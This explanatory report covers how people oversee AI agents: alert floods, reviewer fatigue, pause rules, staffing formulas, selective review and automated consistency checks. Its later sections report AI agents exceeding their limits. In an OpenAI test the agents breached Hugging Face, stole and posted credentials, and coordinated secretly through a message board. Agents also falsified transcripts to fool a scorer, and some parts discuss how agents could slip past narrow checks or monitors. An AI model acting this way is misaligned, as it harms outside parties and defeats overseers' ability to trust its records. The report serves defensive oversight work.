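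An employer can have the reviewer read a few discarded alerts chosen at random, but this finds faults slowly. If the reviewer reads two of the 180 alerts discarded each day and recognizes 90% of the real ones they read, a fault that produces one discarded alert a day will take about 100 days to find on average. Random sampling is better for estimating how often the filter is wrong than for catching a particular fault.

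Even alarms that operators are right to discard can be useful. Stanton and colleagues describe a study by Sanquist and Fujita of a control room display that used color coding and cut the number of alarms by 80%. Operators using it took more actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. The display changed several things at once, so the missing alarms may not be the cause. But Stanton and colleagues think that alarm reduction deprives operators of information, because operators use even routine alarms to follow what the plant is doing. They recommend defining and presenting alarms better instead of blocking ones that have already gone off. For an overseer, that would mean moving low-priority alerts out of the way but keeping them searchable.

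### When more escalation catches less

An approval checkpoint is also a filter that lets an agent take some actions alone and escalates others to a reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens when each escalation tires the reviewer. The test set was 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the checkpoint escalated everything above a threshold.

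The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, its reliability drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. Turan then tried different thresholds.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
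| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action would stop all the dangerous ones if the reviewer never tired. Because this reviewer does tire, escalating everything lets more dangerous actions through than escalating at a lower rate. The best rate is still high, and even at that rate a large share of the dangerous actions get through.

Turan makes clear that this result comes from a model, which assumes the shape of the fatigue curve and was not based on measurements of human reviewers. The simulated reviewer never recovers, so the model leaves out the effect of breaks and shift changes. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than in an ordinary working day. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so Turan regards the miss rates as lower bounds.

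The result depends on informative risk scores as well as fatigue. Every review in the model has at least a 20% chance of stopping a dangerous action, so if the scores were no better than chance, escalating more would always stop more danger on average. Escalating less helps only because low-scoring actions are mostly safe, so leaving them out lets the reviewer reach the dangerous ones sooner, while still fresh. An employer with a poor risk scorer and a tired reviewer therefore can't fix the problem by raising the threshold.

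It is also somewhat unclear what the scorer should aim for. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer, and the three agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Atkinson's human operators disagreed about alarms in a similar way.

### Protecting the quiet channels

Filtering reduces an overseer's load, but doesn't ensure that she spends the saved time on quiet channels. Designers can bring those channels back to her attention in several ways.

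One way to stop one channel from covering another is to reserve part of the screen for each. Older control rooms did this with panels that gave every alarm its own light in a fixed place. Stanton and colleagues describe the trade-off between these panels and scrolling lists. A list shows the order in which alarms arrived, but earlier ones scroll off the screen. A panel keeps every alarm in view, but an operator looking at one part of it can miss a new light in another, and an alarm looks like all the others once someone has acknowledged it. Reserved space would stop the security feed from covering Maria's refund log, but it wouldn't make her look at the log or help her see that two normal lines together indicate a fault.

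A timed prompt asks the overseer to look elsewhere at set intervals. One prompt to check the refund log during the 48 minutes would have given Maria a 50% chance of spotting the double payments. Four prompts would have raised the chance to 94%, but at three minutes a check, they would have taken a quarter of her time away from the data leak. In the model with 3 bits of attention, that lost time outweighs the better chance of spotting the payments, unless she is tunnelling or wrong about how safe the log is. A prompt is also another alert that the overseer can miss. The crew of Flight 401, for example, didn't react to the altitude chime.

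Grouping alerts that have one cause would save more attention in a flood. If one broken supplier connection sets off 40 alerts and a refund fault sets off one, grouping leaves Maria two items to read instead of 41, and the refund fault is much easier to see. In Waymo's blackout, hundreds of cars needed much the same guidance about dark traffic lights, so one answer for a whole district might have replaced many separate ones, though each junction can have its own hazards. The Louisiana experiments support this idea only indirectly, because they grouped alarms by priority, not cause, and the benefit was smaller for professionals than for students.

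Grouping alerts under a shared cause is dangerous when that cause is wrong or only part of the explanation. OpenAI's responders effectively did this by hand on 27 June, and the explanation they found made the activity look less alarming than it was. Software that did this automatically would add the next warning to a group that someone had already marked as explained.

### Pausing when nobody can answer

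These designs all require the overseer to look at something. A safe default determines what an agent does if she doesn't look. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits a basic safety alarm in a process plant, together with the operator's response, with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. Atkinson complains that risk assessments often claim this factor without real evidence. For an overseer who is busy with another emergency, the factor may be close to 1, meaning almost no reduction.

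Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has aimed for its chain-of-thought monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a system to terminate tests automatically if nobody responds.

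Under the rule, uncertainty is enough reason for responders to pause a run, whereas they previously needed a reason to stop it. If the rule had also covered the network alert of 19 July, a pause would have been due after about half an hour instead of the five and a half hours that responders took.

"False positive" could mean two things. Under a strict reading, the flag on 27 June was true because the port sweep really happened, so the run should have stopped. Under a looser reading, the flag was false because a hacking test explained the sweep. The rule would have made a difference that day only under the strict reading, but security analysts used to benign triggers may well prefer the looser one.

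Half an hour can be too long to wait for an alert. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board 26 minutes after they first took data from its servers. If a notification takes 30 minutes and the decision another 30, an agent can keep acting for up to an hour. An employer could set a shorter limit for agents that can move money or reach outside systems, or pause them first and investigate afterwards.

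Needless pauses also cost money. If a pause costs $2,000 in lost work and an unchecked incident would cost $1 million, pausing is worthwhile when the flag has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. If the pause shuts down a service and costs $200,000, that chance has to exceed 20%. This calculation leaves out any harm from the pause itself, such as the congestion in Waymo's blackout.

Frequent pauses can also weaken the rule. Suppose ten severe alerts arrive each week, responders clear seven in time, and the other three each stop a test for four hours. The team loses 12 hours of testing a week, mostly because of false alarms, and its managers may press responders to clear alerts faster. Under that pressure, responders could declare a flag false without understanding it. An employer can reduce the temptation by making pauses less disruptive, for example by saving an agent's work so that it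 can resume where it stopped, and by keeping a record of why each flag was cleared.

OpenAI's rule applies only after a flag, so it would not have helped with Maria's refunds, which set off no alert. The shop needed a default triggered by her absence, such as letting the refund agent pay only if someone has checked its log in the last 24 minutes, twice her usual interval. If she had last checked just before eight, the payments would have stopped at about 8:24, halfway through the incident, and the customers still waiting for refunds would have got them later that evening.

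## How many people are needed, and who should watch what

Pausing an agent that nobody has checked limits the damage it can do, but it sits idle until somebody checks it. If agents often wait for hours, the organization running them may need more overseers or a different division of work. Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can manage, and queueing theory can be used to estimate how long machines wait when several people share the job. On an ordinary day, both methods can suggest that there are enough overseers, but that answer can be badly wrong during an incident.

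### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, work out fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. (This kind of neglect is planned, so it differs from what happened to Maria's refund log.) Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put the robot right. The formula is

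fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an agent can work alone for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, the fan-out is 10. The overseer helps each agent in turn and gets back to the first just as its 18 minutes run out. A robot that needs constant steering has a neglect time near zero and a fan-out near 1. Olsen and Wood use a variant of the formula in *Fan-out* to explain why nobody can drive two cars at once.

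Both times are hard to estimate. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by putting simulated robots in random places and timing how long they kept making progress. The results were much too long, partly because real users stepped in early when they saw trouble coming or didn't trust the robot. Interaction time probably grows with the number of robots, since the user has to decide which one to help next and remember what it was doing. If each additional agent added 15 seconds to the 2-minute interaction time, the fan-out in the example would fall from 10 to about 6.

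It can be hard to tell when an AI agent's performance has dropped. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be getting closer to its target while heading into a dead end. Maria's refund agent looked as productive as ever while it paid everyone twice, so by this measure she could have left it alone all night. It would be safer to base the time between checks on the damage the agent could do. If double refunds would cost the shop $500 an hour and the shop can tolerate a loss of $200, someone has to check the agent every 24 minutes. Halving the agent's maximum payment rate would double that time, but customers would wait longer for their money.

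### Time spent waiting for a person

The formula assumes that a person turns up the moment an agent needs one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it for drones by adding waiting time to interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another, or because the operator hasn't noticed it needs help. If agents in the earlier example wait an average of 4 minutes, the fan-out falls from 10 to 4.

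Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction on 12 people, each of whom supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Including the waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was 36% even when the software armed and fired the weapons by itself and gave the operator 30 seconds to object. Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected formula as an upper limit, not a forecast.

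Most of the waiting time, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, occurred because operators hadn't noticed a problem. Cummings and Mitchell counted such a wait only when the operator was doing nothing else, so the figures leave out problems that went unnoticed because of an emergency elsewhere. Operators can evidently lose track of four drones even when no emergency is distracting them.

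One version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and problems piled up later in the session. Giving overseers a planning tool for quiet moments could cause the same problem.

### When one agent needs constant attention

Adding waiting time doesn't make the formula work for an incident, because the formula still treats all agents as alike. Suppose an overseer has ten agents, each taking 10% of her time, and one suddenly needs all of it. The average demand rises to 19% per agent, so the formula estimates that she can handle about five. In fact she can handle only the one that needs all her time, which leaves the other nine unsupervised.

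An employer should therefore base staffing on the number of overseers who remain free during an incident. Two overseers with a fan-out of 10 can run 20 agents on an ordinary day. If an emergency with one agent occupies one of them completely, the other can look after ten of the remaining 19 agents, and nine have no overseer. The employer needs a third overseer to keep all 20 covered through one such emergency, though that person will seem unnecessary most of the time.

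### One hundred agents and three overseers

When overseers share the work of answering agents' questions, the questions can be modelled as a queue. Suppose 100 agents ask a total of 60 questions an hour, or 0.6 each, and an answer takes two minutes on average. One overseer can answer 30 an hour, so three can answer 90 and are busy 67% of the time. That is just below 70%, the level at which people's performance gets significantly worse, according to research that Cummings and Mitchell cite. If questions arrive at random and vary in difficulty as textbook models assume, the average wait is 53 seconds.

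Then a supplier changes its website, all the agents get confused, and the number of questions triples to 180 an hour. The overseers still answer 90 an hour, so after an hour 90 questions are waiting, and a new one will have to wait an hour. When the agents go back to asking 60 an hour, the overseers can reduce the backlog by only 30 an hour, so clearing it takes three hours. Over the full four hours, the average wait is 30 minutes.

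| Overseers | Share of time busy on an ordinary day | Questions waiting after the surge | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 90 | 3 hours |
| 4 | 50% | 60 | 1 hour |
| 5 | 40% | 30 | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 33% | 0 | – |

The fourth overseer makes the most difference, because a bigger team both builds up a smaller backlog and has more spare time to clear it. (The table ignores random variation, which would leave even six overseers with a short queue.)

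The example also assumes that agents keep working while they wait and may ask more questions. If each agent instead stops until it has an answer, it can't ask more questions in the meantime, and only about 42 are outstanding after the hour. The backlog then clears in about another hour. This is easier on the overseers, but at the peak about 42 of the 100 agents are idle.

The employer thought three overseers were plenty because it assumed the agents' questions would be independent. If 100 agents run into unrelated problems and ask an average of 60 questions an hour, more than 90 will arrive in about one hour out of 8,500, or roughly once a year of round-the-clock work. An hour with 180 would essentially never happen. But agents that share a model, software and suppliers can all get stuck at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. The odds of that depend on how often the supplier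 changes its website.

This mistake is more tempting with larger fleets. If agents ask questions independently, the total from 400 agents varies proportionally less than the total from 100, so a manager can safely leave a smaller margin for random variation. But a shared fault still triples the questions from 400 agents, and the smaller margin leaves less spare capacity to handle them.

An incident can also cause a backlog without adding any questions. If one of the three overseers leaves to deal with an emergency, the other two can answer exactly 60 an hour. They have no spare time to recover from a busy spell, so the queue tends to grow while their colleague is away.

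### Operator ratios and response times

The number of machines per person is the easiest staffing measure to publish, but Waymo has been inconsistent about publishing it. At a 2 March 2026 hearing on the blackout, the company declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of remote operators to operating cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. It also wouldn't say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. Two weeks earlier, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had reported about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars.

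Supervisors can't use that figure to answer their question. It is a worldwide number from February, some of the 3,000 cars may be parked, and the 70 staff include a specialist team that deals with collisions and emergency services. The staff also respond to requests and don't continuously monitor any cars, so the ratio measures Waymo's capacity to respond, not how closely anyone watches a car that hasn't requested help.

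Even an exact ratio of staff to cars would mean little without the rate of requests for help. If each of 43 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, one person is busy 36% of the time. If each car sends three, each hour's requests would take more than 64 minutes to answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one person for 43 cars is enough.

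California regulates response times instead. Since 1 July 2026, the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* has required companies seeking, renewing or changing a permit to test driverless cars to certify that they have a dedicated telephone line for emergency services, with enough staff to answer within 30 seconds. Whoever answers must know the car's situation, and the company must have staff who can immobilise the car or get it moved. The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), confirms the 30-second limit. The underlying statute, which FindLaw reproduces, covers commercial services as well as tests and makes no exception for days when calls surge.

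The blackout shows why such a rule might help. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. City officials complained of slow responses to their staff, including one that took almost an hour. These delays are better evidence of neglect than the slow replies to the cars, because the surge seems to have drawn staff away from the hotline. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the emergency services were probably calling more often too.

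Meeting a tight limit requires extra staff. Suppose a hotline gets six calls an hour, each lasting about five minutes. Under the same textbook assumptions, one person would leave 48% of callers waiting more than 30 seconds. Two would leave 9% waiting and three about 1%, but each of the three would be on the phone only 17% of the time. In an emergency, a company might be tempted to staff the hotline with people who normally handle the cars' requests. The rule would then protect the hotline while those requests were neglected, which no regulator measures.

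### Shared staff and reserved staff

Sharing one queue among all overseers is the easiest way to shorten average waits. If the three overseers in the example each handled a separate third of the agents, one might have several questions waiting while another had none. The average wait would be four minutes instead of 53 seconds. Bush (2015) similarly applies queueing theory to drone operators who share a fleet in *Shared UAV enterprise operator pooling framework (SUAVE)*.

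However, if people are free to go wherever the need seems greatest, they may all end up on the urgent channel, much as stock exchange dealers turned to their busiest stocks. An employer can prevent this by keeping one person off the urgent work. In Maria's shop, that person could have kept up the usual checks on the refund log.

Reserving one overseer to check logs slows work on everything else. When four overseers share a queue of 60 questions an hour, the average wait is about 10 seconds, but it goes back up to 53 seconds when only three share it. The surge then leaves 90 questions waiting instead of 60, and the overseers take three hours to clear them instead of one.

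Whether this is worth it depends on how well the overseers know where the trouble is. In the rational inattention example, a colleague who brings Maria a fourth bit of attention and can spend it anywhere cuts the total loss to 9.6. A reserved colleague, barred from the security feed, would split the bit between the refund log and the approval queue, and the total would be 10. But if the refund agent secretly shares the fault, so that the true value of its log is 64, the total is about 47 with the flexible colleague and 40 with the reserved one. On these invented numbers, reserving the colleague is better when the chance of a hidden shared fault is above about 6% and the overseers aren't already allowing for it.

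A reserved overseer won't necessarily stay attentive. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a situation through boredom as well as overload, and this person watches channels where nothing seems to be happening while colleagues struggle with an emergency. One person can also check only so many agents. Reading the logs of 100 agents at three minutes each takes five hours, so the reserved overseer would get through 16 in a 48-minute incident.

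Other professions have long had to keep routine work going during emergencies:

- When a large fire empties several fire stations, fire departments often move crews from elsewhere to cover them. Under the Incident Command System, which American emergency services use to organise a response, a supervisor normally directs between three and seven people.
- Air traffic control centres divide busy airspace into more sectors, each with its own controllers, and merge the sectors when traffic is light.
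- Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, often have a second person on call behind the first. In a serious incident, one engineer coordinates the response and leaves the repairs to others.

These arrangements are customs that grew out of experience. Fire departments' practice of covering empty stations is the closest to a reserved overseer, and it makes sense because a second fire can start at any time. But the fact that an arrangement is common doesn't show how much neglect it prevents, or that the same numbers suit people watching software. A supervisor of seven firefighters can expect them to notice and report most problems themselves, which Maria couldn't expect of her refund agent. The 70% limit on busy time has more research behind it, including a queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload, but that research concerns how well people do their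 work, not which channels they neglect.

### Who can stop an agent

An overseer who finds a problem may have to find someone with the authority to deal with it, which also takes time. Suppose one question in ten needs a manager's approval and takes the overseer 20 minutes instead of two. The average answer then takes 3.8 minutes, and the three overseers can handle only 47 questions an hour. With 60 arriving, the queue grows even on an ordinary day. Letting overseers make those decisions themselves would restore the lost capacity without hiring anyone.

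OpenAI plans to clarify these decision rights as part of its response to the Hugging Face breach. According to its technical report, a protocol will specify who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, order other containment measures, coordinate warnings to affected outsiders and approve a restart. It will also list the behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and the teams that must take part. OpenAI is separately building tools to halt whole groups of tests by type of agent or task, so that responders would not have to find each run individually.

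Two of these changes relate directly to what went wrong. The message board that responders found on 27 June would have counted as unauthorised coordination, so their judgement that the run could continue would not have been final. Somebody would also have had to approve the restart of testing on 7 July and could have asked what else was known about the agents, though that person would still have needed to hear about the message board. The report describes plans and doesn't say who will hold which right, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the arrangement would be quick enough at five on a Sunday morning.

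It may be sensible to let many people pause an agent but only a few restart it. A needless pause of a software test is usually easy to undo, while a mistaken restart can do harm that is hard to undo. The case for this arrangement is less clear for a service that people depend on.

### Choosing what to review

No realistic number of overseers can read everything, so several researchers have looked for better ways to choose. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, start with a company that uses AI to predict people's answers to many questions and can afford a limited number of real human answers to correct it. If the company knew how hard each question was, it should collect human answers in proportion to

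√(importance × difficulty ÷ cost)

where difficulty is the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's prediction. Difficulty differed by a factor of ten across the 68 survey questions in the study. With equal importance and cost, the hardest question would therefore get about 3.2 times as many human answers as the easiest. Every question gets some, whereas the simplest rational inattention model gives many channels nothing.

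In practice the company doesn't know in advance how difficult each question is, so the method learns this as answers come in. It estimates how much another answer to each question would help, adds a margin for uncertainty, and picks the question with the highest total. A question with few answers has a large margin, so the method is more likely to pick it. A similar habit would help an overseer who has stopped reading a log because she believes it is safe, since it would prompt her to check the log again.

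Ye and colleagues' method matched the accuracy of an equal division with up to 22.7% fewer human answers in a synthetic test, but only up to 4.5% fewer on real data from a survey of more than 2,000 people. Neither test involved agents or incidents. The method also aims for accurate averages, whereas an overseer is usually looking for a rare fault. It assumes that the difficulty of each question doesn't change, but the overseer most needs to find the agent that has just become unreliable.

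Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, study which parts of a single document's review need human judgement. They used up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and split each review into ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence. A language model assessed all ten, and a selection rule chose three for humans to judge as well. The rule picks aspects where human opinion varies in ways the AI doesn't capture and where that variation affects the final score. With human judgements on only those three, predictions of a paper's average score were about as accurate as with human judgements on all ten. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by how much the AI and humans disagreed, worked substantially worse.

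This was a reconstruction from old reviews, and no reviewer worked under the rule. Another language model extracted the human judgements from what reviewers had written, which Tan and colleagues say probably makes the accuracy look better than it would be in use. The result still suggests that an overseer could skip much of an agent's output with little loss, if past records reliably show which parts matter.

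A third proposal takes account of how busy the overseer is. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a submarine technician who handles weapons systems and also watches a cybersecurity display. Their system would estimate the technician's workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, how often it manoeuvres and how many other vessels are nearby. When the technician was busy, the system would handle more low-value alerts itself and show only the riskiest step of a serious one. If the submarine's communications were active, making an attack more likely, the system would lower the threshold for showing alerts however busy the technician was.

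Nobody has tested this system. Conklin and colleagues call its central claim, that such data can predict when human review gets worse, a hypothesis. In an incident like Maria's, the system would mostly automate the triage she was already doing. It would have kept the refund log from her while she was busy, because the log looked low-risk. Letting agents influence the workload estimate is also risky, because an agent that could make its overseer look busy might receive less scrutiny. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals partly because an attacker could manipulate them.

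Like a bad alert filter, all three methods can keep missing the same things indefinitely. Tan and colleagues' rule settled on the same three aspects for every paper. If an overseer checked only three aspects of an agent's work, an agent that learned which three could exploit the lack of checks on the rest. This is the main argument for random full audits, which check everything about a few jobs picked by chance. Conklin and colleagues similarly provide for regular compulsory reviews and a stored copy of every alert the system handled by itself.

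Such audits needn't add much work. If an overseer normally checks three aspects of each job and audits 5% of jobs on all ten, she does about 12% more work, assuming each aspect takes equally long. If an agent hides a fault in the unchecked aspects of 20 jobs, she has a 64% chance of fully auditing at least one of them, though she might still miss the fault. Those odds hold only if the audits continue during incidents. Because audits are easy to postpone when something urgent comes up, they are a good job for the person who isn't allowed to join the urgent work.

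## What automated consistency checks can and cannot cover

Random audits still take a person's time. An automated consistency check requires no one's attention until it finds a disagreement, and it keeps running when another channel becomes urgent. If Maria's shop had automatically compared the refund agent's reports with the payment company's books every five minutes, the check would have run nine times while she dealt with the security alert.

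In rational inattention terms, a program's attention has a nearly constant price as long as there is computing to spare, because an employer who wants more checks can buy more computing. METR used AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, at a cost of roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI had to raise METR's limit on how much text the agents could process each minute by a factor of ten. If all of a company's AI monitors share a limit like that, a surge of activity in one place could slow the checks everywhere else. Simple comparisons of two numbers need so little computing that a shared limit would hardly affect them.

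### Evidence that agents ignore

When a team of agents fails, its records often contain evidence that something was wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases (about 60 runs), no agent acted on it. The mistakes typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and a further two thirds of the run usually passed before the failure showed, so there would often have been plenty of time for a check.

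Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A program that compared the staff directory with a list of employees could have flagged the new name immediately.

The 72% probably makes the job look easier than it is. When the AI model Claude labelled the runs, it had the information that each one had failed, which makes a contradiction easier to find. The sample also included no successful runs, so the search's false-alarm rate is unknown.

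The study made another finding with a plain text search, which needed no such judgement. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. People who had earlier labelled the runs had mostly blamed other agents.

Noticing a mistake wasn't enough to correct it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 runs, but no response removed the error.

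### Four things a program can compare

Comparing an agent's report with an independent record would have helped Maria most. Suppose the refund agent reports 40 refunds worth $2,000, but the payment company's books show 80 payments worth $4,000. The program can flag the mismatch without identifying its cause. The check works whether the agent is confused or dishonest, because the payment company records each payment itself.

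Where no outside record exists, a program can compare one agent's account with another's. For example, the stock agent may report ordering 200 mugs while the agent that schedules deliveries expects 2,000. At least one of them is wrong, though the program can't determine which. If the delivery agent copied its figure from the stock agent's message, the two figures will match even if the supplier received a different order.

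A program can also check a system's current state against a fixed rule, such as "only people on this list may have administrator accounts". OpenAI's agents created two administrator accounts on Artifactory, the store of software packages, almost nine days before responders discovered the intrusion. Comparing the store's administrator accounts with an approved list every hour might have exposed the intrusion the same evening. But the agents controlled the store by then and could perhaps have hidden the accounts from any list the store produced. The right rule is also easy to choose now that we know what the agents did.

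Finally, a program can match events across different teams' logs. The shop's warehouse records returned parcels and its finance department records refunds. Matching the two logs by order number would show two refunds for one parcel, even though neither log looks odd by itself. This could help when knowledge is split between people, as it was when shared credentials linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's.

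Matching logs is harder when they weren't designed for it. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. They also picked 100 messages at random from the agents' board, searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A company could run the same comparison every day, since a message with no matching action means a log is incomplete or somebody has altered it.

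### Sixty thousand checks a day

Suppose a company has 1,200 agents, about as many as joined the main message board at OpenAI, and each makes 50 checkable claims a day. The program then has 60,000 claims to check each day. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it produces 60 false alerts a day. At 3%, it produces 1,800.

Suppose also that 20 of the day's claims are false, that the program catches 18 of them, and that an overseer needs three minutes to review each alert.

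| False-flag rate | False alerts a day | All alerts per ten minutes | Hours of review a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 | 0.5 | 4 | 23% |
| 1% | 600 | 4.3 | 31 | 3% |
| 3% | 1,800 | 12.6 | 91 | 1% |

Even if a check is right 97% of the time, handling the alerts here would take more than eleven people working eight-hour shifts. The alerts would arrive faster than the usual threshold for an alarm flood all day.

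Many false flags have ordinary causes, such as recording delays. If the refund agent reports a payment at 8:00 and the payment company records it at 8:20, a check at 8:05 finds a payment missing. Waiting half an hour before comparing would remove that flag but also give a real fault half an hour to do damage. The check could instead raise an alert only after two disagreements in a row. If false flags were independent, this would cut a 3% rate to 0.09%, or 54 a day. They usually aren't, because a late payment that is missing at 8:05 is probably still missing at 8:10.

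Maria is still needed even with a good check. An alert about double refunds at 8:10 would reach her in the middle of the security incident. That would still be a great improvement, because the quiet channel could now interrupt her and suspending the refund agent might take only a minute. If she doesn't have a minute, the program has to pause the agent without her. This is reasonable if the check's alerts are usually real, but with the 3% check, 99 of every 100 pauses would be unnecessary.

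### Faults that pass every check

An automated check compares only what someone has programmed it to compare. Suppose the shop has a rule that no customer may get back more than they paid. A customer who paid $40 is owed $10 for a chipped mug, and the refund agent pays the $10 twice. The total is $20, which is less than $40, so the check passes. Comparing the agent's report with the payment company's books would catch this error, provided the agent reports only one payment. But if the agent misreads the policy and gives everyone $20 for a chipped mug, its report and the books will agree even though the refunds are wrong.

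Agents can also change their behaviour in ways that a narrow rule doesn't cover. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, agents left messages in a different form from their notes in May. A program that looked for the old kind of note would probably have found nothing. A broader rule, that agents in separate sandboxes mustn't communicate, would cover both, but somebody would have to work out every form such communication could take.

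Sometimes a rule has no automated check. Under the instructions for ExploitGym, the hacking test, agents had to use one particular security flaw and would fail if they used another route. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to verify this. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. An employer can look for such gaps by deliberately breaking each rule in a harmless way and seeing which violations go unreported.

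### When two models agree

Many checks use a second AI model to evaluate the first one's work, because a simple program can't verify whether a contract summary or a piece of research is accurate. A second model is much less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time, and when they agree there is only a 1.2% chance that the answer is wrong. If the second model instead repeats half of the first one's mistakes, that chance rises to 5.6%, and comparing their answers exposes only 50% of the first model's mistakes, down from 90%. Agreement therefore doesn't prove much, but disagreement is still worth investigating because it means one of the models is wrong.

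Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and models picked among them at random, the figure would be about 33%. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so buying the monitor from another supplier may help less than an employer would hope. Test questions differ from agents' work, though, and some have one wrong answer that would tempt almost anyone.

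METR's analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reviewing. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as something innocuous. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR had another analysis agent look again, and that agent suggested the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

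This is a single anecdote, and METR found no specific sign that either reviewer was deliberately misleading it. But anyone who had counted the two reviews as separate opinions would have become more confident in the wrong conclusion. METR expects that different instructions would have reduced some of these problems. It also says it couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without AI help, so avoiding AI reviewers entirely isn't realistic.

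### Altered records

Automated consistency checks depend on the accuracy of the records they read. METR found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it evaluated, by making the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test of the method, and the setup steps were visible in the transcript. However, METR's automated search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true number is probably higher. More skilful falsification would also be harder to find.

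OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The two statements may be about different logs or different runs, since OpenAI's appears in a discussion that also covers training. If monitors read the same transcripts that METR did, at least some of those transcripts contained false entries.

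If a log copies whatever an agent's computer reports, an agent that controls the computer can falsify the log without touching the stored file. Such a log is secure in storage but not independent of the agent. The payment company's books are safer because the company creates the entries as well as storing them. For an agent that writes code, the nearest equivalent might be a record of network traffic kept on a machine the agent can't access.

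Checks can give agents a reason to tamper. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get past a scorer they believed existed, and at least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. METR saw no sign that they were trying to fool human readers, which is somewhat reassuring about their motives. But a human overseer who relied on those transcripts would still have been misled.

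### Looking less because a check exists

People may stop reading a log once a program is checking it, much as participants in the flight simulator monitored less well when busy with other tasks. On an ordinary evening, Maria's four looks at the refund log in 48 minutes give her a 94% chance of spotting the double payments. If the shop installs a check that would catch 80% of such faults and she keeps looking as before, the combined chance is about 99%, provided her misses are unrelated to the program's. If she stops looking, the chance is 80%, which is lower than it was without the check.

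During the security incident, however, she wasn't going to open the log anyway, so the check raises the chance of catching the fault from zero to 80%. An employer could get most of both benefits by keeping the routine inspections and using the program as a backup for when they lapse. It may be hard to persuade overseers to keep reading a log after a program has caught all the easy faults, and theory suggests they would be right to read it somewhat less.

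### Testing a monitor on a known incident

Some monitors are AI models that read an agent's actions or written reasoning and judge whether anything looks wrong, rather than comparing records. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), these monitors are now the main oversight of agents that AI companies use internally, and are often built from the developers' own models.

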